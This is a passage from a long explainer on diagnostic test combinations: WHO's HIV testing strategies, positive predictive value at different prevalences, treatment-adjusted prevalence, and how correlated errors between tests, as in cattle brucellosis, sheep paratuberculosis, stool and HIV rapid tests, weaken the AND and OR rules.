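| Reactive | Reactive | Assay 3 reactive | HIV-positive |
| Reactive | Reactive | Assay 3 nonreactive | Inconclusive; return in 14 days |
| Reactive | Nonreactive | Repeat of assay 1 nonreactive | HIV-negative |
| Reactive | Nonreactive | Repeat of assay 1 reactive | Inconclusive; return in 14 days |

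A client with an inconclusive result repeats the whole testing sequence after 14 days, which gives antibodies time to appear if the infection is recent. If the result is still inconclusive, the clinic reports the client as HIV-negative. WHO cautions that people with signs of advanced HIV disease may produce too few antibodies for a clear result because their immune systems are damaged.

Clinics do not use assay 3 when assay 2 is nonreactive, because no assay 3 result could then lead to an HIV-positive diagnosis. Using assay 3 as a tie-breaker would mean diagnosing by majority rule, which WHO rejects because it leads to more false diagnoses.

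Repeating assay 1 helps mainly when the original result was a one-time mistake, such as a misread strip. If something in the client's blood reacts with that product, it will probably react again. Suppose 100,000 people take the test, 1% of them have HIV, and each assay has 98% specificity. If the two assays err independently, about 1,940 uninfected people will be reactive on assay 1 and nonreactive on assay 2. If the repeat also errs independently, only about 39 of them will still have inconclusive results, but if every false reaction recurs, all 1,940 will. WHO describes inconclusive results as rare, which suggests that the products in use have higher specificity than 98% or that some false reactions don't recur.

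### Why the threshold was 5%

WHO now asks for three reactive tests, but the number used to depend on how common HIV was in a country. *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes* (Tippett Barr, Lowrance and colleagues, 2021) traces WHO's testing strategies to 1997. For years WHO asked for two consecutive reactive tests in countries where at least 5% of adults had HIV, and three where fewer did.

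The threshold follows from WHO's target of a PPV of at least 99%, which means that no more than one positive diagnosis in 100 is false. WHO also asks for tests with at least 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the figures used in the earlier example of 10,000 people. A reactive result on a test with exactly those figures multiplies the odds of infection by 49.5. If the tests are conditionally independent, two reactive results multiply the odds by 49.5², or about 2,450, and three multiply them by about 121,000.

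At 5% prevalence, the odds of infection start at 1 to 19. Two reactive tests raise them to 2,450 to 19, or about 129 to 1, a PPV of 99.2%. At 1% prevalence, two reactive tests raise the odds only to about 25 to 1, a PPV of 96.1%, so about 4 in 100 diagnoses are false. A third reactive test raises the odds to about 1,225 to 1, a PPV of 99.9%.

A PPV of 99% means final odds of 99 to 1, so the same calculation gives the lowest prevalence at which each number of tests meets the target:

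| Reactive tests required | PPV at 5% prevalence | PPV at 1% prevalence | Lowest prevalence for a 99% PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 72.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Two | 99.2% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Three | 99.98% | 99.9% | 0.08% |

The two-test rule meets the target only above a prevalence of 3.9%, so a threshold of 5% left a small margin. That margin depends heavily on specificity. If both tests had a specificity of 97% instead of 98%, two reactive results would be enough only above a prevalence of 8.3%. WHO's 2015 guidance, as Fonner and colleagues describe it, set a higher minimum specificity of 99% for assays 2 and 3. With that minimum, two reactive results would be enough above a prevalence of 2%, but at 1% prevalence the PPV would be only 98%.

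WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2024) reports similar figures from a model that includes repeat tests after conflicting results. With two tests, the model gives a PPV of 99.1% when 5% of the people tested have HIV and 95.4% when 1% do.

Results in the field can be worse. WHO cites a study of Nigerian household survey data in which the two-test strategy had a PPV of 94% at a prevalence of 1.4%. The calculation with independent errors and minimum accuracy gives 97%, so about twice as many positive diagnoses were false as it predicts. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* used specimens from six African sites to simulate combinations of tests, and found PPVs from 75.8% to 100% under the strategy for high-prevalence settings. Some tests performed poorly, and some gave false positives on the same specimens. The 5% threshold was therefore safe only if a country's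 tests met the standard and their errors were independent.

HIV prevalence in the United States is much lower than 5%, yet the US algorithm allows a diagnosis after two positive tests. Two can be enough if the laboratory tests are more specific than WHO's minimums. At a prevalence of 0.5%, for example, a screen with 99.8% specificity followed by an assay with 99% specificity would give a PPV of 99.6%, assuming that both detect 99% of infections and err independently.

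### Why fewer people now test positive

The prevalence in these calculations is the share of people being tested who have HIV. National prevalence was once a reasonable estimate of this share, but treatment has made the two figures diverge. People on treatment live longer and remain in the national count, but most of them have no reason to take another test.

Suppose a country has 1,000 adults, and 100 of them have HIV without knowing it. If a clinic tests everyone, 10% of those tested have the virus. Suppose 80 of the 100 then start treatment and stop coming for tests. Of the 920 adults who might still be tested, only 20 have HIV, or 2.2%, although the national prevalence is still 10%.

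Tippett Barr and colleagues call this lower figure **treatment-adjusted prevalence**. It removes people on treatment from both the number with HIV and the adult population:

Treatment-adjusted prevalence = (H − A)/(P − A)

Here H is the number of adults with HIV, A is the number of them on treatment, and P is the total number of adults. In Zimbabwe in 2019, H was about 1,270,000, A was about 1,014,000, and P was about 9,922,000. The 256,000 adults with HIV who were not on treatment made up 2.9% of all adults not on treatment.

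The first three columns of figures below come from their 2019 data. The last column gives the PPV of two reactive tests at the treatment-adjusted prevalence, assuming the tests just meet WHO's minimums and err independently.

| Country | Adult prevalence | Share of those with HIV on treatment | Treatment-adjusted prevalence | PPV of two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 12.8% | 79.8% | 2.9% | 98.6% |
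| Malawi | 8.9% | 78.5% | 2.1% | 98.1% |
| Kenya | 4.5% | 75.0% | 1.2% | 96.7% |
| South Sudan | 2.5% | 18.2% | 2.1% | 98.1% |

By 2019, national HIV prevalence no longer indicated how many tests a country needed. Under the old rule, Zimbabwe and Malawi would have used two tests because more than 5% of their adults had HIV, while South Sudan would have used three. Yet among adults not on treatment, HIV was about as common in Malawi as in South Sudan.

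In Malawi in 2008, 13.0% of people tested for HIV were positive, and about 14% of people with HIV were on treatment. By 2018, about 77% of people with HIV were on treatment, the number of tests had more than tripled, and only 3.1% of people tested were positive. The fall in the share of positive results was largely a sign of success, but it made each positive result less reliable.

Treatment-adjusted prevalence is only a benchmark, because people who come for testing are not a random sample. Patients at health facilities are more likely to have HIV than adults in general, so the tests that health workers routinely offer them should be positive more often than the benchmark suggests. In Zimbabwe in 2018, 5.1% of these routine tests were positive. Some people who already know they have HIV also test again, which raises positivity further. Positivity can also fall below the benchmark. In the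 former Nyanza province of Kenya, where treatment-adjusted prevalence was 3.5%, only 0.8% of routine tests were positive, and Tippett Barr and colleagues found that health facilities were not offering testing consistently. At 0.8% positivity, about 1 in 20 diagnoses based on two reactive tests would be false. To estimate its own PPV, a program should therefore use the prevalence among its own clients.

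### The move to three tests everywhere

WHO (2019) encouraged all countries to move toward three consecutive reactive tests, whatever their national prevalence, and its 2024 guidelines recommend this outright. *Country adoption of WHO 2019 guidance on HIV testing strategies and algorithms* found that, as of 2021, only 21 of 47 national policies in WHO's African region required three reactive tests. Among the 11 countries with high HIV prevalence, Zimbabwe was the only one to require them.

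Malawi later switched to three tests as well. WHO reports a projection that only 1.5% of people tested there would be positive by 2025, which would have reduced the PPV of the two-test strategy to about 97%. According to an analysis led by Malawi's health ministry, in 2023 the third test prevented at least 371 people in selected facilities from being wrongly diagnosed and starting lifelong treatment.

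The third test is cheap because few people need it. The model in WHO's guide to preventing misdiagnosis gives these outcomes per 100,000 people tested:

| | 1% have HIV: two tests | 1% have HIV: three tests | 10% have HIV: two tests | 10% have HIV: three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False HIV-positive diagnoses | 47 | 1 | 43 | 1 |
| False HIV-negative results | 10 | 12 | 100 | 120 |
| Inconclusive results | 41 | 87 | 55 | 170 |
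| Total cost (US$) | 365,198 | 366,830 | 384,903 | 408,796 |

When 1% of those tested have HIV, the stricter rule prevents 46 false diagnoses for an extra US$1,632, or about US$35 each. That is far less than a lifetime of unnecessary treatment would cost. But the stricter rule also gives two more infected people a negative result and requires 46 more people to return for another test.

The case for a third test is weaker when 10% of the people tested have HIV. The third test then prevents 42 false diagnoses, but it produces 20 more false negatives and costs about US$570 for each false diagnosis it prevents. On these figures, two tests would be better if a missed infection is considered more than about twice as bad as a false diagnosis. Few national programs now see such high positivity, so using one rule for all countries does little harm in practice, and no country has to change its procedure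 as its positivity falls.

Inconclusive results also mean different things in the two settings. The table's source gives enough detail to work out that about 10 of the 87 people with inconclusive results have HIV when prevalence is 1%, compared with about 100 of the 170 when it is 10%. Most of those infected people should test positive on all three assays when they return, but that helps only if they do return. (The model repeats both assay 1 and assay 2 after they disagree, while the current strategy repeats only assay 1, so the counts are approximate.)

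### When one reactive result is enough

Blood services use similar tests but apply the OR rule instead. If a service uses both an antibody test and an RNA test, a reactive result on either can keep the blood from being used. Services discard a donation because of a reactive screening result, without needing to establish that the donor is infected.

Suppose that a blood service screens 100,000 donors, 10 of whom have HIV, using one test with 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity. (Actual donor screening tests are usually more specific.) If the service discarded every reactive donation, it would discard about 10 infected donations and 2,000 safe ones, so a reactive donation would have only a 0.5% chance of being infected. Discarding it is still right if giving a patient infected blood is more than about 200 times as bad as wasting a safe donation. Most people would agree that it is, because the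 service can usually replace the blood, while the patient would have HIV for life.

The same reactive result can be enough to discard the blood but far from enough to diagnose the donor. A 0.5% chance of infection is far too low to justify telling someone that they have HIV, so the donor needs confirmatory testing.

WHO recommends that prenatal clinics consider a rapid test that detects antibodies to both HIV and syphilis. A woman whose HIV result is reactive needs reactive results on two more assays before she is diagnosed with HIV. If the syphilis result is reactive, WHO recommends immediate treatment in settings with limited resources, even though the antibodies may come from an old infection that has been cured. Untreated syphilis can severely harm the baby, and treatment can begin with a dose of penicillin at the same visit, whereas HIV treatment lasts for life.

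WHO also accepts less evidence before treating babies for HIV. Babies may carry their mothers' antibodies, which makes antibody tests unreliable for diagnosing them, so clinics use nucleic acid tests. A baby starts treatment immediately after one positive result, while the clinic repeats the test. If the repeat is negative, the clinic runs a third test before stopping treatment. WHO expects a larger share of positive results to be false as fewer mothers pass on the virus, but it would still rather treat some uninfected babies briefly than delay treatment for infected ones.

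## How correlated errors change the accuracy of a combination

WHO's old 5% threshold and the usual formulas for the AND and OR rules assume that tests err independently. When tests tend to err on the same people, each formula needs an extra term, which can be much larger than the product of error rates it is added to.

### The extra term

Suppose two tests each wrongly flag 2% of healthy people. If their errors are independent, 4 out of 10,000 healthy people (0.04%) test positive on both. If 24 people (0.24%) test positive on both instead, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is the **conditional covariance** of the two tests among healthy people.

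The other three groups change by the same number. Each test still flags 200 people, so 20 more double positives means 20 fewer people in each of the two discordant groups (176 instead of 196). The total is still 10,000, so the double negatives rise by 20, to 9,624.

Let c₊ be the covariance among people with the condition and c₋ the covariance among people without it. The formulas become:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
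|---|---|---|
| **AND rule** | Se₁Se₂ + c₊ | 1 − [(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) + c₋] |
| **OR rule** | 1 − [(1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + c₊] | Sp₁Sp₂ + c₋ |

Fanshawe and colleagues credit this approach to Vacek's *The effect of conditional dependence on the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1985). Both covariances are zero under conditional independence. They can be negative, but Dendukuri and Joseph note in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (2001) that positive values are more common in practice.

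A positive covariance reduces both the gain and the loss in accuracy from each rule. Doctors use the AND rule to gain specificity, and a positive c₋ reduces that gain. A positive c₊ reduces the rule's loss of sensitivity, because when one test detects a case, the other is more likely to detect it too. Under the OR rule, a positive c₊ reduces the gain in sensitivity, as Stryhn and colleagues point out, while a positive c₋ reduces the loss of specificity.

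### The limits

The AND rule flags only people who test positive on both tests. It therefore can't produce more false positives than the more specific test does alone, so it is at least as specific as that test.

The algebra gives the same result. Dendukuri and Joseph give the upper limit of c₋ as the smaller specificity minus the product of the two specificities. Putting that limit into the AND formula cancels the products and leaves the larger specificity. Likewise, the upper limit of c₊ is the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities. At that limit, the AND rule is as sensitive as the less sensitive test.

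Applying these limits to the COVID-19 tests that Pokharel and colleagues modelled shows how much depends on their assumption of independence. The antigen test had 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and PCR had 90% and 98%.

| | Independent errors | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|
| AND rule, sensitivity | 63% | 70% |
| AND rule, specificity | 99.94% | 98% |
| OR rule, sensitivity | 97% | 90% |
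| OR rule, specificity | 95.06% | 97% |

With complete dependence, both rules are worse than PCR alone. The AND rule has PCR's specificity but the antigen test's lower sensitivity, and the OR rule has PCR's sensitivity but the antigen test's lower specificity. *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests* (Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues, 1994) concludes that combining completely correlated tests adds no information.

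In the border-screening scenario, where 0.05% of people are infected, the PPV of the AND rule is about 34% if the tests' errors are independent and below 2% if they are completely dependent. The true value is probably somewhere in between. When nobody has measured the covariances, Fanshawe and colleagues advise analysts to check how much the results change across the possible range. Here the range is too wide to plan a screening program without data on joint errors.

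The AND rule can even lower the PPV if the tests share false positives but not correct detections. Suppose everyone with a false positive PCR also has a false positive antigen test, while among infected people the two tests are independent. At 20% prevalence, PCR alone gives 18,000 true positives and 1,600 false positives per 100,000 people, a PPV of 92%. The AND rule removes none of the false positives but loses 5,400 of the true positives, so the PPV falls to 89%.

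Negative covariance would reduce false positives under the AND rule, but only slightly when the tests are accurate. In the example of 10,000 healthy people, independent errors produce only 4 double false positives, so negative covariance could remove at most 4, while positive covariance could add up to 196.

### Why a weak correlation matters

Covariances are hard to compare between pairs of tests, so analysts often convert them to correlations. Among healthy people, the correlation is

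ρ₋ = c₋ / √[Sp₁(1 − Sp₁)Sp₂(1 − Sp₂)].

The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two tests always give the same result. The next table uses the same 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the condition, and two tests with 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It varies the correlation among healthy people and assumes that the AND rule finds 98 of the 100 cases at every correlation.

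| Correlation among healthy people | False positives, AND rule | PPV, AND rule | False positives, OR rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 96% | 392 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 81% | 373 |
| 0.25 | 52 | 65% | 344 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 49% | 295 |
| 1 | 198 | 33% | 198 |

A correlation of 0.1, which most fields would consider weak, multiplies the AND rule's false positives by about six here, because the rule would produce so few if the tests' errors were independent. If two tests have the same false positive rate f, the second test wrongly flags a fraction f + ρ₋(1 − f) of the people whom the first wrongly flagged. When f is 2% and ρ₋ is 0.1, that fraction is 11.8%, compared with 2% under independence. A second positive result then multiplies the odds of disease by only about 8, instead of 49.5.

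The compensating gain in sensitivity is small for tests this accurate. Even complete dependence would raise the number of cases found only from 98 to 99.

### False positives in cattle

Brucellosis is a bacterial disease of animals and people, and eradication programs cull cattle that have antibodies to it. Many programs apply the AND rule to two antibody tests, the rose bengal test and the complement fixation test. *Specificity dependence between serological tests for diagnosing bovine brucellosis in Brucella-free farms* (Mainar-Jaime, Muñoz and colleagues, 2005) evaluated this pair on 125 uninfected cows. The cows came from herds known to have false positives caused by *Yersinia enterocolitica* O:9, a bacterium that provokes similar antibodies.

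The rose bengal test was positive for 17 of the cows and the complement fixation test for 7. If the tests' errors were independent, one cow would be expected to have a false positive on both, but six did. The specificity of the AND rule was therefore 95.2% instead of the predicted 99.2%. The complement fixation test alone had a specificity of 94.4%, so also requiring a positive rose bengal test eliminated only one false positive.

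Mainar-Jaime and colleagues were not surprised by this dependence, because both tests use whole cells of the same bacterium and mainly detect the same class of antibody. They also note that Stryhn and colleagues had found a similar degree of dependence with such tests in pigs.

A common measure of agreement between tests is **kappa**, which is 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Stryhn and colleagues show how it relates to the conditional covariance. Within one true status, the covariance adds to both kinds of agreement, double positives and double negatives, so the observed agreement exceeds chance by twice the covariance. Among uninfected animals,

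kappa = 2c₋ / [Sp₁(1 − Sp₂) + Sp₂(1 − Sp₁)],

where the denominator is the rate of disagreement that independence predicts.

Kappa can mislead in two ways. If researchers calculate it for infected and uninfected subjects together, even independent tests can appear related. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, kappa is 0.32 for this reason. Kappa can also look modest among uninfected subjects alone when one test has many more false positives than the other. For the 125 cows it is only 0.46, although six of the seven cows with false positives on the better test also had false positives on the other.

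Mainar-Jaime and colleagues therefore report the covariance as a share of its largest possible value, which for this pair is 83%. But that figure is not enough to choose the best pair of tests either. The rose bengal test and a competitive ELISA (another antibody test) had only 25% of their largest possible covariance, yet the AND rule had the same specificity, 95.2%. The ELISA gave 17 false positives on its own, compared with 7 for complement fixation, which cancelled the benefit of the smaller overlap. A program choosing between pairs should directly compare how often both tests give a false positive.

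The result also depended on which uninfected cows were tested. If they had come from herds without the *Yersinia* problem, both the rose bengal and complement fixation tests would have shown 100% specificity, and there would have been no false positives to correlate. A laboratory could therefore find no shared false positives when validating a pair of tests in one region, but many when using the same pair in another.

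For herds with this problem, Mainar-Jaime and colleagues prefer a single test, an indirect ELISA that was negative for all 125 uninfected cows and positive for 98.9% of 189 infected ones. They chose its cut-off using the same blood samples, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new samples. Still, its specificity would have to fall by nearly 5 percentage points before the test was no better than the recommended pair.

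### Adding a different kind of test

A second test of a different kind may share fewer errors with the first. In *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017) studied 1,197 French sheep from flocks with paratuberculosis, a chronic bacterial disease. They tested each sheep with two ELISAs for antibodies and a PCR test for the bacterium's DNA in feces. They did not know which sheep were infected, so they estimated the tests' accuracy and covariances with a latent class model, which treats true infection status as unobserved.

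Each ELISA detected about 18% of infected sheep. If the two ELISAs had missed cases independently, the OR rule would have detected 32%. With the estimated covariance of 0.108, it detects about 21%, less than 4 percentage points more than the first ELISA alone. By contrast, adding an ELISA to the PCR test raises sensitivity from 47.5% to 56.6%, almost exactly as it would if the two tests missed cases independently. Mathevon and colleagues explain that shedding bacteria and producing antibodies are poorly correlated in infected sheep, so the two kinds of test detect different animals.

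This makes the ELISA and PCR a good pair for the OR rule but a poor one for finding cases under the AND rule. Requiring both to be positive detects only 8.7% of infected sheep. Requiring both ELISAs to be positive would detect about 14% because they detect many of the same sheep, even though PCR is far more sensitive than either ELISA.

The two ELISAs also give false positives on many of the same sheep. If their errors were independent, 0.3% of uninfected sheep would test positive on both, but the estimated covariance raises this to about 3.2%. When one of the ELISAs is paired with PCR, the rate is about 0.2%. The AND rule therefore needs tests that detect the same infected sheep but rarely give false positives on the same uninfected ones, and neither pair meets both conditions.

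Laboratories can also have more tests than they need. *Log-linear and logistic modeling of dependence among diagnostic tests* (2000) used published data on animals of known status to see which tests were still useful once the others were available. Three of five antibody tests were enough to diagnose toxoplasmosis in pigs, and two of six were enough for brucellosis. For paratuberculosis in cattle, one of three antibody tests and both fecal tests were needed.

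### The same stool test twice

Tests are most likely to share errors when they are the same test. Fanshawe and colleagues give the full results for the 1,309 patients who took the stool test for blood twice:

| First test | Second test | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 8 | 63 |
| Positive | Negative | 1 | 66 |
| Negative | Positive | 0 | 48 |
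| Negative | Negative | 1 | 1,122 |

Fanshawe and colleagues first ignored the second results to show what an analyst would conclude from one round of testing. The first test had a sensitivity of 0.900 and a specificity of 0.901. If a repeat had the same accuracy and erred independently, the OR rule would have a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.811. The actual sensitivity was 0.900 and the actual specificity was 0.864. The specificity was higher than predicted because many of the repeat's false positives were patients the first test had already flagged.

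That overlap lowers the specificity of the AND rule. Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, the first test was positive for 129 and the second for 111. If the errors were independent, about 11 patients would have tested positive on both (129 × 111/1,299), but 63 did. The AND rule's specificity was therefore 95.2%, rather than the 99.2% expected with independent errors. Both figures happen to match those for the cattle. The second test was positive for 49% of the patients with a false positive on the first test, but for only 4% of those with a true negative.

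A patient with one positive result had a 6.5% chance of having cancer. A second positive result raised the chance to only 11% (8 of 71), but would have raised it to about 40% if the errors had been independent.

The correlation between the two tests was 0.479 among patients without cancer and 0.667 among those with it. The first test found nine cancers and the second found eight of the same nine, so the overlap was as large as it could be. A correlation can reach 1 only if both tests are positive equally often, so 0.667 was the highest value possible here and means complete dependence.

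Only ten patients had cancer, however, so this correlation is very uncertain. If the one patient whom both tests missed had tested positive on the repeat, the OR rule would have found all ten cancers and the correlation would have been −0.11. When Fanshawe and colleagues used a model that allows for cancers missing from the hospital records, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.07 to 0.93 among patients with cancer and 0.40 to 0.56 among those without. The data are therefore good evidence that false positives recur, but they provide little evidence about whether missed cancers do.

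### Why repetition stops helping

Repeating the stool test, like repeating assay 1 in HIV testing, corrects chance errors but not errors with a lasting cause. The test detects blood from any source, so a patient with a harmless condition that bleeds regularly may test positive every time, and a tumor that does not bleed may be missed every time.

Two tests with 90% sensitivity can therefore perform very differently when repeated. If one test has an independent 90% chance of detecting any given cancer each time, two rounds under the OR rule will find 99% of cancers. If the other always detects the same 90% of cancers and misses the rest, it will still find only 90% however many times it is repeated. A study that tests each patient once can't reveal this difference, because both tests would show 90% sensitivity.

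Most real tests are somewhere in between, with a chance of error that varies from person to person. If each person's chance stays the same from round to round and their errors are otherwise independent, the covariance between errors in two rounds equals the variance of that chance across people with the same true status. The covariance is zero only if all of those people have the same chance of error.

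Severity of disease is a common reason for such variation. Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of finding parasites in a stool sample under a microscope, which is easier in severe infections because there are more parasites. If severity also affects a second test, both tests will tend to miss the same mild cases, even if they work in different ways. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that the covariance is largest when people either have or lack some trait that strongly affects both tests.

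Even a rare trait can limit what repetition achieves. Take the test with 98% specificity and the 9,900 healthy people, and suppose that 99 of them (1%) always test positive because of some lasting trait. The other 99 false positives happen by chance. Requiring more positive results then has this effect:

| Positive results required | False positives if all errors are chance | False positives if half of them persist |
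|---|---|---|
| One | 198 | 198 |
| Two | 4 | 100 |
| Three | fewer than 1 | 99 |

If 1% of healthy people always test positive and the group includes 100 true cases, the PPV stays near 50% however many times the laboratory repeats the test. The usual formula doesn't account for this limit. According to *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, the number of repeat tests needed to reach a given PPV is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the test's likelihood ratio. By this formula, reaching a 99% PPV at 1% prevalence takes 2.4 tests, so three would be enough.

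The stool test data allow a rough estimate of what a third round would do. If some patients without cancer always test positive and the rest do so only by chance, about 4.6% of patients would have to be in the first group to match the observed counts. A third test would then clear only about 3 of the 63 patients with two false positives. It would clear more if the tendency to bleed varied gradually between patients, but two rounds of testing aren't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

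Fanshawe and colleagues cite Politser's *Reliability, decision rules, and the value of repeated tests* (1982), which examines numerically how correlation affects the AND and OR rules. They also cite models in which the covariance between repeated tests depends on the time between them. Waiting before repeating a test is useful if the cause of the error is likely to pass, such as a brief infection, but a permanent cause requires a different kind of test.

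### Overestimating the probability of disease

Doctors who multiply likelihood ratios also assume that the tests are independent. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, lists the ease of this calculation among the method's advantages. If the tests share false positives, the ratio for each positive result after the first should be smaller than the published ratio for that test alone.

Van Walraven, Austin and colleagues (2009) state their conclusion in their title, *Correlation between serial tests made disease probability estimates erroneous*. Fanshawe and colleagues cite the paper as evidence from simulations that accuracy estimates are biased if analysts ignore that the first result determined who took the second test. The size of the bias depends on factors including prevalence and the dependence between the tests.

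Chiecchio and colleagues measured how correlated errors affect disease probabilities in real patients. They compared 441 people with normal thyroid function and 112 people with an underactive thyroid, using two blood tests for the hormone triiodothyronine, one for the total amount and one for only the part not bound to proteins. Under the AND rule, the specificity would have been 99.8% if the tests' errors were independent, but the measured specificity was 98.6%.

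That difference looks small, but it means that the false positive rate was seven times as high as predicted. The effect on the PPV depends on how many healthy people there are for each patient:

| Healthy people per patient | PPV if errors are independent | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| 9 | 96.1% | 82.1% |
| 27 | 90.3% | 64.9% |
| 81 | 73.5% | 35.1% |

The measured sensitivity of the AND rule was also higher than predicted, 62% instead of 52%, which by itself would have raised the PPV. Chiecchio and colleagues had expected the PPV to rise for this reason and were surprised when it fell. The extra false positives mattered more, especially where the disease was rare. (The measured rate amounts to only about six people out of 441, and the interval for the last PPV in the table runs from 23% to 62%.)

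Chiecchio and colleagues had expected little trouble among healthy people because the two hormone measurements were only weakly correlated in that group, at 0.28. When they used this correlation in a mathematical model, it predicted a PPV of 51% for the rarest case in the table, which was closer to the measured 35% than the prediction that assumed independence but still too high. The 0.28 is an average over all healthy people, most of whom have ordinary hormone levels. False positives come from those with extreme levels, and Chiecchio and colleagues concluded that the average did not describe the correlation at those levels.

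Even so, they suggest a rule of thumb that relies on this average. Under the rule, doctors should stop assuming independence if the correlation is above 0.3 or if either test's sensitivity or specificity is below 95%. Among the healthy people in this example, the correlation was 0.28 and both specificities were at least 95%, so the rule would have accepted independence for false positives, the errors that halved the PPV. Counting the healthy people who test positive on both tests avoids this problem, but accurate tests produce so few of them that the count requires a large sample. Even the thyroid study had only about six.

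## Shared false positives in HIV testing

HIV programs test so many people that some have counted how often two tests wrongly react to the same blood, which laboratories call **shared false reactivity**. Retesting with a different kit, by a different worker or at a later date may reveal the mistake, depending on what caused it.

### Why two tests react to the same blood

A rapid HIV test contains a few of the virus's proteins, and a line appears if antibodies in the client's blood bind to them. Antibodies that the body made against something else sometimes bind too, which is called **cross-reactivity**. If two kits contain the same protein, the same cross-reactive antibody can cause a false positive on both. Several rapid tests use gp41, a protein in the virus's outer envelope.

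HIV test kits from different companies may use the same proteins. Only a limited number of HIV proteins are suitable for rapid tests, according to *Self-reported HIV-positive status but subsequent HIV-negative test result*. Companies also relabel one another's products, and *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* warns that two brands may therefore use the same protein preparation.

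Some infections also make the immune system produce many kinds of antibodies at once, a few of which may bind to HIV proteins. *Accounting for False Positive HIV Tests* cites a Congolese study of seven rapid HIV tests in patients with sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease. During the illness, the tests' specificity ranged from 39.1% to 98.3%. Two years after treatment, it had improved for six of the seven, though the change was statistically significant for only three. Antibodies from HIV vaccine trials can cause false positives in participants for up to 20 years, according to *HIV diagnosis during acute infection*.

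Human error can also affect both tests. A worker who misreads a faint line on one kit may misread the next, especially if the first result leads them to expect the same again. *Optimizing HIV testing services in sub-Saharan Africa* (Eaton, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2019) models people who come to a clinic after a reactive self-test and need two more reactive tests to be diagnosed. If each false reactive self-test gives the worker a 5% chance of misreading the first clinic test, false diagnoses rise from 0.86 to 2.98 per 10,000 uninfected people.

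Each cause calls for a different remedy:

| Cause of the shared error | Another rapid test on the same blood | The same tests on fresh blood, by another worker | An RNA test on fresh blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies that bind to a protein in both kits | Helps if it uses other proteins | No help while the antibodies last | Helps |
| General immune activation | Sometimes helps | Helps once the illness has passed | Helps |
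| Misreading by one worker | Little help if the same person reads it | Helps | Helps |
| Mislabeled blood | No help | Helps | Helps |

Different laboratory assays can also give false positives for the same person. *HIV serology false positivity among expatriates from Africa* describes 11 people in Oman who tested positive on several antigen/antibody assays and on a differentiation assay, but had no detectable HIV RNA. Laboratories in three other countries confirmed that they were uninfected. Doctors following the American algorithm would have diagnosed all 11 with HIV after two tests, and would have seen the first sign of the mistake when they measured RNA before treatment.

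### Double positives in Bukavu

In 2004, staff at an HIV program in Bukavu, in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, noticed that some patients still had high counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Repeat tests showed these patients did not have HIV. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the program with the health ministry, supervised testing more closely, but the false positives continued.

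*The Evaluation of a Rapid In Situ HIV Confirmation Test* (Klarkowski, Wazome and colleagues, 2009) analyzed results for 2,864 clients from January to May 2006. Nurse counselors gave every client two rapid tests, Determine and Uni-Gold, and recorded whether each rapid test's line was strong or weak. Both tests were positive for 365 people, and the program obtained a Western blot for 229 of them.

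| Rapid test lines | Confirmed by Western blot | Negative or indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 205 | 7 |
| At least one weak | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 205 | 24 |

The 24 unconfirmed samples are 10.5% of the 229. Klarkowski and colleagues call this the "false-positive rate", but it is the share of positive diagnoses that were wrong, or one minus the PPV. If the same share of all 365 double positives was wrong, about 38 of roughly 2,537 uninfected clients were positive on both tests. The false positive rate would then be about 1.5%, compared with 0.04% for two independent tests that each have 98% specificity.

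About 11% of the clients had HIV, which kept the positive predictive value (PPV) near 90%. Klarkowski and colleagues calculate that with equally accurate tests, the PPV would fall to 77.8% at 5% prevalence and 57.6% at 2%. WHO's two-test rule was supposed to guarantee a PPV of 99% at 5% prevalence.

Twelve of the 24 unconfirmed samples showed a single band on the blot, for antibodies to gp41. This is good evidence that a shared protein caused some of the errors. The other 12 showed no bands, so gp41 explains them less convincingly. Klarkowski and colleagues suggest general immune activation, which might be common among people displaced by war into areas with unfamiliar infections, but they could not test this in their study.

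Misreading is unlikely to be the main cause. Laboratory technicians repeated both rapid tests on 330 samples and got the same results as the counselors every time, even about which lines were weak, though they knew the original results. A mislabeled tube would not explain the pattern either, because the blot used plasma from the same client sample as the rapid tests.

Early infection is harder to exclude, since the Western blot can be negative in the first weeks and the program had no RNA tests. Klarkowski and colleagues point out that Determine detects lower levels of antibody than Uni-Gold, so an early infection should not produce a weak Determine line. But this argument applies to only 8 of the 17 weak positives. The other 9 had a strong Determine line and a weak Uni-Gold line, and some of these people may have been recently infected.

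The choice of samples probably made little difference. Shanks, Klarkowski and O'Brien (2013) report in *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* that a cheaper antibody confirmation test, run on all 330 samples that reached the laboratory, failed to confirm 34 of them (10.3%).

Clinics in and around Lagos used similar kits, Determine with either Uni-Gold or Stat-Pak, and had much better results. *Potential for false-positive HIV test results using rapid HIV testing algorithms* (Audu, Okoye and colleagues, 2015) found that 13 of 2,228 people with a positive diagnosis were uninfected, a PPV of 99.4%. The paper does not give the share of all clients who had HIV, so some of the difference from Bukavu could come from higher prevalence in Lagos.

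### Letting a third test decide

Many programs still let a third test settle a disagreement between the first two, although WHO objects to such tie-breakers. According to *A public health approach to addressing and preventing misdiagnosis*, they do so because it is convenient and allows an immediate diagnosis.

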